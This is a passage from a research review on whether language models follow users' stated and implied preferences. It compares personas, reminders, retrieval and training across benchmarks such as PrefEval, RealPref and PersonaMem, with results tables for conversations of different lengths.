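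With the persona, Llama's win rate for personalization rose from 38.2% to 39.8%, but its win rate for following instructions fell from 30.6% to 29.2%, and its overall win rate from 32.5% to 31.3%. The comparison should have favored the persona, because without it the model had no information about the user beyond the current conversation.

Larger models don't necessarily write more useful personas. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five general models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-235B, write personas summarizing users' past choices between pairs of answers. A judge model then used each persona to predict which of two new answers the user had preferred. On PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the judge was right 56.3% of the time without a persona and 56.8% to 57.5% with one. On Chatbot Arena, another collection of user comparisons, personas lowered its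 accuracy from 64.4% to between 61.0% and 63.9%. With a second judge, personas raised accuracy by about two points on PRISM but mostly lowered it on Arena.

Balepur and colleagues' results for prompting are more favorable. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples, either with or without personas, and compared its answers. On advice questions, the answers with personas fit the persona better in 62.5% of cases and worse in 20.2%. On everyday dialogues, the advantage was smaller (46.6% against 35.1%), and the judge more often rated the answers without personas higher in general quality.

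These comparisons are easier to win than those of Jin and colleagues, because the judge checked whether each answer fit a particular persona and only one of the two prompts contained it. Jin and colleagues tested whether a persona written by the model led to answers that fit the user's history. If a prompt includes "The user dislikes jazz", a plan without jazz shows that the model can use that sentence, but not that it could have worked out the dislike from the user's remarks.

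### Choosing the relevant parts

Much of a detailed persona is irrelevant to the query. In *PERSONA* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues built 1,586 synthetic users from US census data and added personality traits, values and habits. They gave models these profiles along with questions on which people disagree. An answer passed if a judge model found it needed no revision to suit the persona. Without the profile, only about 5% of answers passed.

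Their most useful finding is that every model did best when the prompt asked it to summarize the relevant parts of the persona before answering the question. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. In the New Orleans example, the summary would keep the user's dislike of jazz and perhaps a bad knee, but drop their job and taste in films.

The results for ordinary chain-of-thought are less clear. According to the paper's text, it lowered performance, often severely, but according to the caption of the results chart, it did better than no chain-of-thought. The researchers had suspected that reasoning made answers mention the persona too openly, but this happened in 36% of answers with chain-of-thought and 33% without it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

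Selecting the relevant parts of a persona addresses models' tendency to work in every trait they receive, whatever the topic. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) found this tendency in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*. Their personas were mostly characters for the model to play, but the pattern remained when the prompt also described the conversation partner.

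Prompts for reasoning or self-correction reduced this overuse only a little. With Llama 3.1 and short personas, the overuse score fell from 0.917 to 0.867 with chain-of-thought and to 0.913 with a prompt to refine the answer. Changing the model's internal activations lowered it to 0.743. A user who wants quiet restaurants could still get the same advice about noise in answers about museums and airport transfers.

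### What training adds

Training models to use personas produced much larger gains in the same studies. Tang and colleagues trained Zephyr on answers that some of the famous people would prefer, with a description of the person before each question, and tested it on people not in the training data. With GPT-4's personas, the trained model beat the original Zephyr without a persona in 64% of comparisons. Its answers with a persona also beat its answers without one in 68% of comparisons, so it had learned to use the description.

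This training lowered the model's scores on general reasoning tests for every persona tested. Removing the persona brought the scores close to their original level, so an application could leave the persona out when a question doesn't call for personalization.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In one, the model rewrote answers that users had complained about and was trained to prefer the new versions. In the other, a reward model used the user's persona to score and rank 64 possible answers to each prompt. Both kinds of training included the persona in the prompt. The table shows win rates against ChatGPT's original answers.

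| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Personalization, no persona | Personalization, with persona | Overall, no persona | Overall, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Trained on rewritten answers | 54.6% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Trained on ranked answers | 61.0% | 62.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

The persona added 7.9 points to personalization after training on rewritten answers, but only 1.3 after training on ranked answers. Most of the improvement came from training and remained when the model had no persona.

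A likely reason is that many of these users wanted the same things. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 77.1% preferred clearly structured answers. A model that learns to write in that style will suit most people without any information about them. The test may therefore reveal little about rarer content preferences, such as a dislike of jazz.

Balepur and colleagues studied less common needs. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on people's choices between responses, one with inferred personas in the training data and one without. Both versions then received a persona with each question. Responses from the version trained with personas fit the given persona better in 45.8% of comparisons and worse in 26.7%. That version's advantage, averaged over personalization and answer quality, was larger for personas inferred from rejected responses. These personas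 describe less common tastes.

The researchers also had eight students write 144 personas and rate the answers. The students found the version trained with personas significantly more personalized on advice questions, with a small improvement on everyday dialogues. This is reassuring because a model wrote the personas used in training, whereas the students described their own needs.

### Separating the person from the situation

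A persona should keep what is stable about the user and leave out what was true only on one occasion, such as a headache on the evening the jazz quartet played.

EpiPersona tries to learn this distinction. It converts each of a user's past choices into a list of numbers and matches that list to entries in a shared "codebook". The entries are patterns the system learned from many users, without preset categories such as "likes humor". A trained model then combines the user's patterns with the current conversation and describes in words what the user probably wants here. A judge model uses that description to predict the user's choice.

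With the same judge as before, EpiPersona reached 59.4% on PRISM, about three points more than the judge without a persona. It reached 66.1% on Arena, a gain of less than two points that could be chance, since the margin of error there is about four points either way. The PRISM score is still only about nine points above a coin toss, which shows how hard it is to predict individual choices from past ones.

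The researchers also tried the same separation with ordinary text. A general persona written by GPT-OSS-120B scored 57.5% on PRISM and 64.1% on Arena. When models adapted a persona to the current conversation, the scores were 57.0% to 57.1% on PRISM and 61.0% to 62.5% on Arena. The researchers call this step a minor improvement, but all of these scores are lower than the general persona's.

That seems to conflict with the *PERSONA* result, where selecting what was relevant to the question helped. The personas may explain the difference. Castricato and colleagues' profiles were correct by design, because they defined the synthetic users. EpiPersona's text summaries were guesses about real people, so a further inference could add to any errors already in them.

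EpiPersona's results also weaken the main argument for written personas, which is that they should help most with topics the user hasn't discussed. When the current conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, accuracy fell by 14.4 and 17.8 points for two methods that infer personas as text, one of them from Balepur and colleagues, but by only 4.3 points for EpiPersona.

### Thinking about the user

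Another approach changes what the model reasons about before it answers. In *PRIME* (2025), Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with "personalized thinking", which starts from a description of the user. They used Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their mind. Given a poster's earlier discussions, the model had to find a reply that had changed that person's mind among dozens of others. The test included 133 posts by 41 people and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

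Ordinary reasoning often did worse than answering directly. The researchers found that it produced broad arguments about the topic and focused too little on the author. In the running example, the model would carefully compare the sights of New Orleans without considering who is visiting.

Written profiles did little better. The table shows the average of four ranking scores for two of the models, where higher is better.

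| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Written profile, two versions | 26.6–27.1 | 26.8–27.0 |
| Training on the user's history | 31.2 | 30.2 |
| Training plus personalized thinking | 34.1 | 32.3 |

To teach a model personalized thinking, the researchers first trained a separate add-on for each user on that user's history. The model then wrote a profile of the user and answered cases from the history. For each case it got right, another copy of the model was given the correct answer and wrote reasoning that restated the profile and led to that answer. The researchers kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained the model to produce it along with its answers.

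This method had the best average score for five of the six models but was less successful on some short tasks. For scholarly titles, for instance, adding personalized thinking to the other methods lowered a word-overlap score from 52.2 to 47.3, perhaps because imitating someone's style needs little analysis.

A version without training also helped. Each model received a few of the user's recent discussions and a prompt to think about the user. This improved every measure except how often the correct reply came first, compared with giving the same discussions without the thinking. It usually did worse than the trained version, but it is the best evidence here that a prompt alone can make reasoning about a user worthwhile.

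Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang also gave the trained system the wrong person's information. Performance fell most when the information came from a similar user, and less when it came from a very different one. They suggest that the model confidently applies a profile that almost fits but relies on general knowledge when the profile is irrelevant. A slightly wrong persona, such as "dislikes live music" for someone who only dislikes jazz, may therefore hurt performance more than one obviously about somebody else.

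### No direct comparison with a reminder

None of these studies uses the same preferences to compare persona-based reasoning with a plain reminder. They mostly compare a persona with no persona, with other uses of the user's history, or with a trained model. Most of the answers also came from small open models, so the results are weak evidence of how the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models would use a persona.

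The closest evidence on PrefEval comes from Chen and Paracha's Leto, where using a short profile worked far better than using the full conversation. That comparison didn't include a reminder either, and the original PrefEval study tested its reminder on different models, so we can't tell from the two results whether a profile or a reminder works better.

When the user states a preference explicitly, a reminder is the more sensible first choice. It takes one sentence and keeps the user's words, while a persona adds a step in which "I don't like jazz" can become something broader. A persona makes more sense when the user has only given hints and the model has to combine them.

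A fair test would use the same conversations and queries with a reminder, with a persona, and with both. The combined condition matters because telling the model to describe the user's preferences also reminds it of them. If a persona beat plain prompting but added nothing to a reminder, its benefit would probably come from drawing the model's attention to the user, and the description would be unnecessary.

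## Long conversations and retrieval

Most of the PrefEval scores so far come from tests with ten unrelated turns, or about 3,000 tokens, between the preference and the question. The gap can easily be thirty times as long when someone keeps using the same chat, so Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests with gaps of 70 turns (about 23,000 tokens) and 300 turns (about 100,000). The table shows how often Claude 3 Sonnet followed an explicit preference, averaged over the 20 topics.

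| Method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 99.0% | 86.8% | 54.9% |
| Retrieval | 92.2% | 77.7% | 69.8% |
| Self-critique | 93.3% | 63.1% | 21.6% |
| Chain-of-thought with examples | 79.2% | 34.1% | 25.6% |
| Plain prompting | 13.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |

As conversations grew from 10 to 300 turns, the score for retrieval fell by 22 points, the reminder by 44 and self-critique by 72. The score for plain prompting had little room to fall, since most of its successes in long conversations are probably luck.

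One topic, learning resources, slightly inflates the average for self-critique after 300 turns. It scored 98%, while every other topic scored below 33%. At this distance, the first draft almost always ignores the preference, and a model that can't find the remark about jazz has no basis for recognizing that its list of jazz clubs is a mistake.

Some methods work much better in multiple choice, where the options hint at the preference. At about 103,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet still picked the right option 78% of the time with retrieval, 74% with the reminder and 71% with chain-of-thought, but only 37% with self-critique.

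### Where the order changes

The other models that Zhao and colleagues tested at these lengths don't all rank the methods in the same way.

| Method | Claude 3 Haiku, 70 turns | Claude 3 Haiku, 300 turns | Mistral 7B, 70 turns | Mistral 8x7B, 70 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 48.3% | 31.8% | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| Retrieval | 63.0% | 51.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Self-critique | 40.5% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 41.1% |
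| Chain-of-thought with examples | 33.9% | 29.9% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| Plain prompting | 8.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 11.5% |

At ten turns, the reminder beat retrieval with both Claude models. Retrieval had moved ahead by turn 70 with Haiku, but only by turn 300 with Sonnet. With Mistral 7B, the two methods were about level at ten turns and retrieval led by 27 points at 70, while Mistral 8x7B still did better with the reminder. In both families, the reminder stayed ahead for longer with the larger model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 8x7B are good at searching a long context themselves, so retrieval would add less.

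The reminder's lead over chain-of-thought also shrinks as conversations get longer. With Mistral 7B, it was more than 30 points at ten turns and had disappeared by 70. With Haiku, the two methods were only two points apart after 300 turns.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval moves the search out of the language model and into a separate program. This program uses an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the list for the question with the list for every earlier exchange (a user's message and the reply to it), then copies the five most similar exchanges into the prompt, just before the question.

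For the New Orleans query, the five retrieved exchanges would ideally include the one in which the user said "I don't like jazz." The others might be about a weekend in Chicago or hurricanes, because PrefEval inserts other people's conversations between the preference and the query.

The prompt around these exchanges also tells the model to "adhere to any preferences I've expressed" that are relevant to the query, so the scores don't show what the retrieved text would achieve without this reminder. The rest of the conversation apparently stays in the prompt too. The Mistral models have no retrieval scores at 300 turns, although five exchanges alone would easily have fit into their context windows. Retrieval in this form puts a second copy of the remark close to the question, but it doesn't shorten the conversation.

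This helps explain why retrieval declines, but more slowly than the other methods. When the search finds the original remark, it hardly matters how far back the remark is. But finding it gets harder as the conversation grows, because the search has to pick five exchanges from a larger number. Five exchanges are almost half of the conversation after ten turns, and less than 2% after 300.

Similarity search also works better for some topics than others. After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88% on hotels with retrieval and 43% with the reminder, but on diet it scored 26% with retrieval and 46% with the reminder. A remark about hotels probably shares many words with a later question about hotels, whereas someone who mentions an allergy may later ask about a dish without naming any ingredient. This is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the search succeeded on each topic.

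### Why ten exchanges were no better than five

When Zhao and colleagues retrieved ten exchanges instead of five, the retrieved text included the user's preference more often, but the model's answers did not improve. They suspect that the additional exchanges distracted the model.

In these tests only one exchange states the preference, so a set of five contains at least four irrelevant exchanges, and a set of ten at least nine. The larger set can help only if that exchange ranks between sixth and tenth. Otherwise it just adds five more irrelevant exchanges. The cases where it could help are also likely to be hard, because an exchange that ranks eighth has no obvious connection with the question, and the model may also fail to connect the two.

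Similarity search can also leave a lot of room for improvement. When *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* tested Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval raised the model's score on explicit preferences from 32.4% to 47.4%, still ten points below the lowest-scoring system that kept compact notes.

### Searching while thinking

The original study's results for the strongest models cover only restaurants. At 300 turns, with a reminder, o1-preview followed 98% of the preferences, the same as after ten turns. GPT-4o fell to 23%, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2%. GPT-4o's score may be unreliable, because Zhao and colleagues include it in a table but write elsewhere that they left the model out at this length to save money.

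Thinking alone did not achieve this. Without the reminder, o1-preview scored 14% after 300 turns, down from 50% after ten. It seems the model could still find the preference after 300 turns but rarely searched for it without being reminded.

A plausible explanation is that a reasoning model can search the conversation before it writes its answer. If it is told to respect the user's preferences, it can look for remarks about food, note that the user avoids gluten, and choose restaurants while that note is still recent in the context. A model that answers directly has to find the remark while writing its first recommendation. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

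Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o calls for the same caution here, because o1-preview uses extra computation. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o a similar amount of computation, for example by having it first list all the preferences it can find. But extra computation doesn't always help. With both Claude 3 models, self-critique did much worse than the reminder, even though it used more model calls.

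### Total length and distance to the query

In PrefEval, a longer conversation also means a greater distance between the preference and the query. The RealPref tests in *Towards Natural Personalization* separate length from distance. One version scatters 140,000 tokens of filler throughout the user's history. Another scatters only 35,000 and puts the remaining 105,000 between the user's last remark and the query. Both histories are about 142,000 tokens long.

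In tests of preferences that emerge from several conversations, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with plain prompting did significantly worse when most of the filler came at the end. That placement put the conversations closer together, which should otherwise have made the task easier. How far back the conversations are therefore matters, even if the total length stays the same.

Length had a less consistent effect on the other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got significantly worse at each step as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, but moving the filler to the end made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no clear decline at any step, probably because it made so little use of preferences in short histories that its scores could hardly fall.

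### When retrieval overtakes the reminder

RealPref then compared a reminder, three worked examples and retrieval in contexts of 142,000 and 247,000 tokens, with most of the filler at the end. At 142,000 tokens, all three methods helped the two GPT-5 models about equally. The prompts for examples and retrieval also contain the reminder, so the reminder alone probably accounts for most of the gain. Once prompted to look, these models could still find the user's remarks in a text of this length.

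Retrieval was the best method for the GPT-5 models at 247,000 tokens, and for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was already the best at 142,000. Context window size doesn't explain these differences, because these conversations fit easily within the limits of both GPT-5 (400,000 tokens) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (more than a million). A model can evidently accept far more text than it can search reliably.

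The PrefEval results show the same pattern at shorter lengths. Retrieval began to outperform the reminder somewhere between 3,000 and 100,000 tokens for three of the four models. With GPT-5, that happened only beyond 142,000 tokens. The switch probably happens at greater lengths with newer models, but neither study tested the current flagship models. A developer can find the length for a particular model by comparing the two prompts on conversations as long as those of the application's heaviest users.

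### Histories of a million tokens

Some newer tests use much longer conversations. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark that tests ten abilities, including preference following, in conversations of 128,000 to 10 million tokens. *MemStrata* (2026) compares a memory system with plain similarity search on BEAM conversations of up to about a million tokens. On 30 questions about preferences, plain search scored 0.874 out of 1 and the memory system scored 0.892.

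This difference is too small to matter with so few questions. Plain search's success is more interesting because the history was about ten times as long as PrefEval's longest. But there is no score for a model that receives the entire conversation, so the result doesn't show that retrieval was necessary.

*MemStrata* also reports results for the same questions with a short and a long history. In both cases the model received a selection of 24,000 tokens, which was about 22% of the short history but only 1.6% of the long one, which had roughly 1.5 million tokens. The model answered 26 of 30 preference questions correctly with the short history and 21 with the long one. The drop could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the selection more often left out relevant remarks from the long history.

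The model can also run its own searches, deciding after each one what to look up next. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) compared this with full histories, written summaries and similarity search, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No method was consistently best. Summaries helped with broad, stable preferences, and the model's own searches helped with tasks that required a lot of retrieval.

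### Finding a preference and acting on it

Better search helps only when the model can no longer recall the preference. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked related questions that made the rule inconvenient to follow. At several points they split the conversation into two copies, and had the model answer the next question in one and restate the rule in the other.

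In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule but had not followed it. The share was still 84.4% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, a weak model that accounted for many of the failures. Tests with up to 50 turns showed the same kind of failure. On average, the models did almost as well after 12 turns (90.0%) as after three (90.9%), so recent models seem to handle short gaps well, at least for explicit rules. A dislike of jazz is harder to apply to travel plans because the user never says that it is relevant to them. Retrieving a preference may add little if the model can still recall it, whereas a reminder at least includes an instruction to apply it.

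Retrieval can even do harm when a preference has changed. If the user who disliked jazz later mentions joining a neighbor's swing band, a search for New Orleans may find the old remark and miss the one about the band. *PGMem* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user who liked lively pubs has since stopped drinking. A question about going out resembles the old conversations about pubs more than the later one about alcohol. The system links each preference to the remarks that support, contradict or replace it, and follows those links after the first search.

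*HorizonBench* tests this problem with histories of about 163,000 tokens, in which users mention a life event but not the preference it changed. The researchers also tried replacing the full history with ten selected turns. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 42% when three kinds of similarity search selected the turns. It scored 42.8% with the ten most recent turns. A search based on shared words found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, no better than random selection (22.1%).

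GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better with only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens, than with the full history, so finding the right conversations would not have been enough. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The remaining difficulty was inferring from the event what the user now wanted.

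### Training as a yardstick

Training results give some idea of how far prompting falls short. When Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to follow preferences without a reminder, the version trained on examples with ten unrelated turns did much better at 70 unrelated turns than the versions trained with five or none.

In *PersonaMem-v2*, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on implied preferences to 53%, higher than GPT-5's. Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A trained memory system scored 55% using 2,000 tokens of notes instead of 32,000 tokens of conversation.

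## Preferences that are implied

Most of the scores so far are for preferences the user stated outright. The table lists five less direct ways a user can reveal a preference, roughly from easiest to hardest for a model. The examples come from PrefEval, RealPref and PersonaMem-v2.

| How the user reveals it | Example | What the model should infer |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among options | Offered four video games, three of them with pixel art, the user picks the fourth. | The user dislikes pixel art. |
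| A passing remark | While planning a school trip to a bookstore, a librarian mentions wanting a café with gluten-free snacks. | Restaurant tips have to suit someone who can't eat gluten. |
| Tone or metaphor | The user wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. | Routine gym workouts are a bad suggestion. |
| Experience over several sessions | The user plans to try the gym and later raves about dancing in a flash mob. | Exercise should be spontaneous and social. |
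| An event that changes an old preference | A user who liked vegetarian recipes starts a fitness routine and asks for high-protein meals. | The old preference may no longer apply. |

A preference is fairly easy to infer from a choice, because the rejected options appear next to the chosen one. It is harder to infer from experience spread over several sessions, since no single remark is enough. It can be hardest to infer from an event, because the conversation still contains an older, clearer statement that points to the wrong answer.

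Some of PrefEval's "implicit" dialogues state the preference almost outright. One user with a peanut allergy picks a fruit salad and adds that they would rather avoid anything with peanuts. Another user, a librarian, explicitly mentions a severe gluten intolerance. *Towards Natural Personalization* criticizes both of PrefEval's indirect forms for this reason. Scores on these forms partly reflect how well a model finds a plain statement in an unexpected place.

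### A choice among options

The table shows how often six models followed a preference that the user had revealed through a choice. The rates are averages across PrefEval's 20 topics, with ten unrelated turns before the question.

| Model | Plain prompting | Reminder | Retrieval | Self-critique | Chain-of-thought with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.3% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 43.3% | 55.5% |
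| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.3% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.4% | 67.3% | 84.6% | 48.3% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 49.6% | 75.6% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 6.8% | 75.6% | 75.2% | 36.4% | 69.9% |

With plain prompting, the two Claude models scored about as low on implied preferences as they did on explicit ones after 300 turns, when most of their successes were probably luck. They apparently made almost no use of the user's choice unless a prompt pointed it out.

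The reminder still worked well for Claude 3 Sonnet, which lost only 8 points compared with explicit preferences. Four other models lost 12 to 21 points, and Llama 3 70B scored about as poorly as before. Scores fell less with retrieval than with the reminder in five of the six models.

Scores fell most with self-critique. Claude 3 Sonnet dropped from 93.3% on explicit preferences to 43.3% on implied ones, and Claude 3 Haiku dropped by about as much. Llama 3 8B lost the least, at 26 points. Self-critique had been nearly as good as the reminder for several models, but it was now far behind for most of them.

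The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. The prompt instructs the model to check its draft against preferences "stated earlier in the conversation", but a user who only picked a comedy show over a jazz quartet hasn't stated any. A model that takes the instruction literally could approve a draft full of jazz clubs. The reminder refers more loosely to "our earlier discussion".

Diet was the hardest topic for Claude 3 Sonnet with a reminder. The model followed 98% of explicit dietary preferences but only 63% of those revealed through a choice. One of PrefEval's dialogues shows why. A user looking for lunch near the office can choose a salad bar, panini, pasta or a pub with burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says the other options "don't work for me". The preference behind this choice is a severe gluten intolerance, but someone who wanted a light meal might have answered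 the same way.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't always identify the preference. They consider the resulting errors acceptable because the best methods still reach about 90% after a short gap. This is fair for the average, but no model got above 65% on diet with any method. Some of those failures may be reasonable readings of an unclear choice.

### A passing remark

In the next table, users mentioned the preference in passing, again with ten unrelated turns before the question.

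| Model | Plain prompting | Reminder | Retrieval | Self-critique | Chain-of-thought with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.3% | 93.2% | 79.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.3% | 61.0% | 50.6% | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 57.3% | 75.6% | 33.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 21.4% | 64.7% | 22.1% | 36.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 43.6% |
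| Mistral 8x7B | 9.6% | 84.9% | 72.6% | 48.9% | 76.2% |

Self-critique also did badly here, even though many of these remarks state the preference. The word "stated" in its prompt therefore can't fully explain the poor results. The model may have failed to find the remark, as in long conversations.

Retrieval scored lower for every model than it did with choices, and Claude 3 Haiku's score fell by 28 points. This is probably because a choice dialogue begins with a question much like the later query. Someone who once asked for lunch options near the office may later ask for restaurants in Rome, and a similarity search can easily match the two requests. The librarian's remark about gluten comes in a conversation about children's books, which has little in common with a question about restaurants.

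Zhao and colleagues report that the Claude and Llama models have more trouble with preferences implied by passing remarks than with those implied by choices, while the Mistral models have more trouble with choices. With the reminder after ten turns, this pattern holds for five of the six models. Llama 3 70B has the largest difference, scoring 49.6% on choices and 21.4% on remarks. Mistral 8x7B scored 9 points higher on remarks than on choices.

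Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, as it did slightly better on remarks at this distance. After 70 turns it fits the pattern, with 77% on choices and 66% on remarks, but by then Mistral 7B scored about the same on both. The family pattern therefore only weakly predicts how a particular model will behave, and the paper does not explain why the pattern occurs.

### When distance matters more than form

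The form of the preference matters less as the conversation gets longer. The next table shows the two Claude models with a reminder.

| Model and gap | Explicit statement | Choice | Passing remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 turns | 99.0% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 70 turns | 86.8% | 76.9% | 66.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 turns | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 10 turns | 91.7% | 80.0% | 61.0% |
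| Claude 3 Haiku, 70 turns | 48.3% | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 300 turns | 31.8% | 37.2% | 28.9% |

After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet did equally well with all three forms. It probably failed mostly because it couldn't find the relevant part of the conversation, and stating the preference plainly doesn't fix that. The indirect forms are also longer than the single-sentence statement, which may make them easier to find.

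Retrieval outperformed the reminder at this length for every form and both models. With retrieval, Claude 3 Haiku even scored higher on choices (58.9%) than on explicit statements (51.4%). This again suggests that an earlier question on the same subject is easier to find than a statement such as "I don't like jazz."

### Tone and experience

RealPref uses subtler hints. It expresses preferences through direct statements, explicit mentions in the middle of another topic, hints in tone, and feedback spread over several sessions. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, models answered with plain prompting and a history of about 37,000 tokens.

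Scores generally fell as users became less direct. The two GPT-5 models did worse with hints than with explicit preferences. They also did significantly worse when users mentioned a preference explicitly while discussing another topic than when they stated it directly. There was no significant difference between hinting through tone and giving feedback over several sessions. The researchers counted a difference only if it appeared in all three of their scores (awareness, alignment and answer quality), so a smaller difference could still exist.

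Feedback over several sessions was no harder than tone, even though the model has to combine remarks from different days. But the later sessions often give strong clues. In the table's example, the user says the flash mob was "so much more fun than any gym session", which is close to an explicit preference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored high when given only the relevant conversations, so these hints aren't very hard to understand in isolation. Even allowing for the shortcuts that multiple choice offers, this suggests that models often miss a hint, or fail to treat it as relevant, when other text surrounds it.

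Notes written in advance can help with implied preferences. The table shows Qwen3-235B's awareness scores (out of 5) in RealPref's comparison of retrieved exchanges with notes from Mem0.

| How the user expressed the preference | Retrieved exchanges | Mem0 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Tone or metaphor | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experience over several sessions | 3.70 | 4.29 |

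The two methods worked equally well with direct statements, but the notes worked better with hints. A search for "how can I stay active?" may find the session about the gym and miss the one about the flash mob. A note can combine both in one sentence, such as "prefers dancing to gym workouts". Part of the advantage may come from GPT-5 mini, which wrote the notes and had used hints much better than Qwen3-235B in the main tests. An application could use a strong model to interpret hints once and a cheaper one to answer everyday questions.

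### Clues in the background

Some clues are in the background of a user's photos and voice messages. For *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which such clues recur. For instance, pet supplies appear at the edge of several selfies, or a cat meows behind the user's voice. The repetition matters because a single meow could come from a neighbor's cat, while a cat that turns up in many messages probably belongs to the user.

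In the main test, other models described the images and sounds in text, and the tested model received these descriptions with the conversation. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts, habits and recommendations.

| Who answered, and from what | Explicit evidence | Background clues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no history | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, full history | 76.9% | 38.3% |
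| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only the evidence in clean text | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, full history | 72.4% | 37.5% |
| People, full history | 83.2% | 82.8% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could answer most of the questions about background clues when given only the evidence, so reasoning from a clue to an answer was not the main difficulty. Hu and colleagues conclude that memory systems fail to preserve and retrieve such clues. More detailed descriptions recovered more of the clues but made the input much longer, and they helped some tasks more than others.

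People who read the same text descriptions of the full history as the models answered 82.8% of these questions correctly, so the descriptions must have contained most of the necessary clues. This suggests that the models failed to use clues they were given. A prompt that tells the model to look for repeated details might help, but the main test didn't include one.

### Extending a preference to a new topic

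A model may also have to apply a preference to something the user has never discussed. In an example from RealPref's rules for generating "generalized" preferences, a user wants bullet points and concise structure in work emails. It is reasonable to use an outline for a meeting summary as well, but it would go too far to conclude that the user is impatient and wants blunt replies in casual chat.

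*Towards Natural Personalization* tested this with histories that contained only the original preferences, which users had revealed through experience over several sessions. With plain prompting, models did worse on the new topics than on the original ones. Reminding them to recall the user's preference improved the results.

Five of the seven models (the two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) scored higher on new topics with a reminder than on the original topics without one. The researchers conclude that these models could extend a preference but tended not to do so without a reminder. The reminder also improved the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on new topics, but both still scored lower there than on the original topics without a reminder.

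The GPT-5 models are not necessarily worse at extending preferences, because they already used the original preferences well without the reminder, and their new-topic scores were compared with that higher baseline. Using the reminder for both kinds of question would be fairer, because it would separate the difficulty of the new topic from the failure to use preferences without being reminded.

The result shows that a one-sentence reminder can help even when nothing in the conversation directly answers the question. But the reminder can't settle how far the model should extend a preference. A user who avoids jazz clubs may dislike the music, the crowds or the late hours, and each reason leads to different advice about an afternoon concert in a park.

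### Guessing from stereotypes

*PersonaMem-v2*, from December 2025, simulates conversations in which people use a chatbot as a tool and hardly talk about themselves. Its 1,000 invented users ask for help with emails, translations and social media posts, and these texts happen to reveal their tastes. For example, a user might ask the model to polish an email declining a friend's invitation to a jazz brunch.

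The researchers tested six OpenAI models, and reasoning models such as GPT-5 mini and o4-mini did best. Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing conversations unrelated to the user did not significantly improve performance. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting hints, since a shorter history should have made them easier to find. But the removed text was about programming and mathematics, which a model can probably ignore easily, and hints could still be hard to find in the remaining 32,000 tokens.

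The breakdown by type of preference is more revealing. It averages over all of the models and both lengths.

| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype about people like the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Defies the stereotype | 33.0% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Somebody else's, which the model must not attribute to the user | 17.5% |

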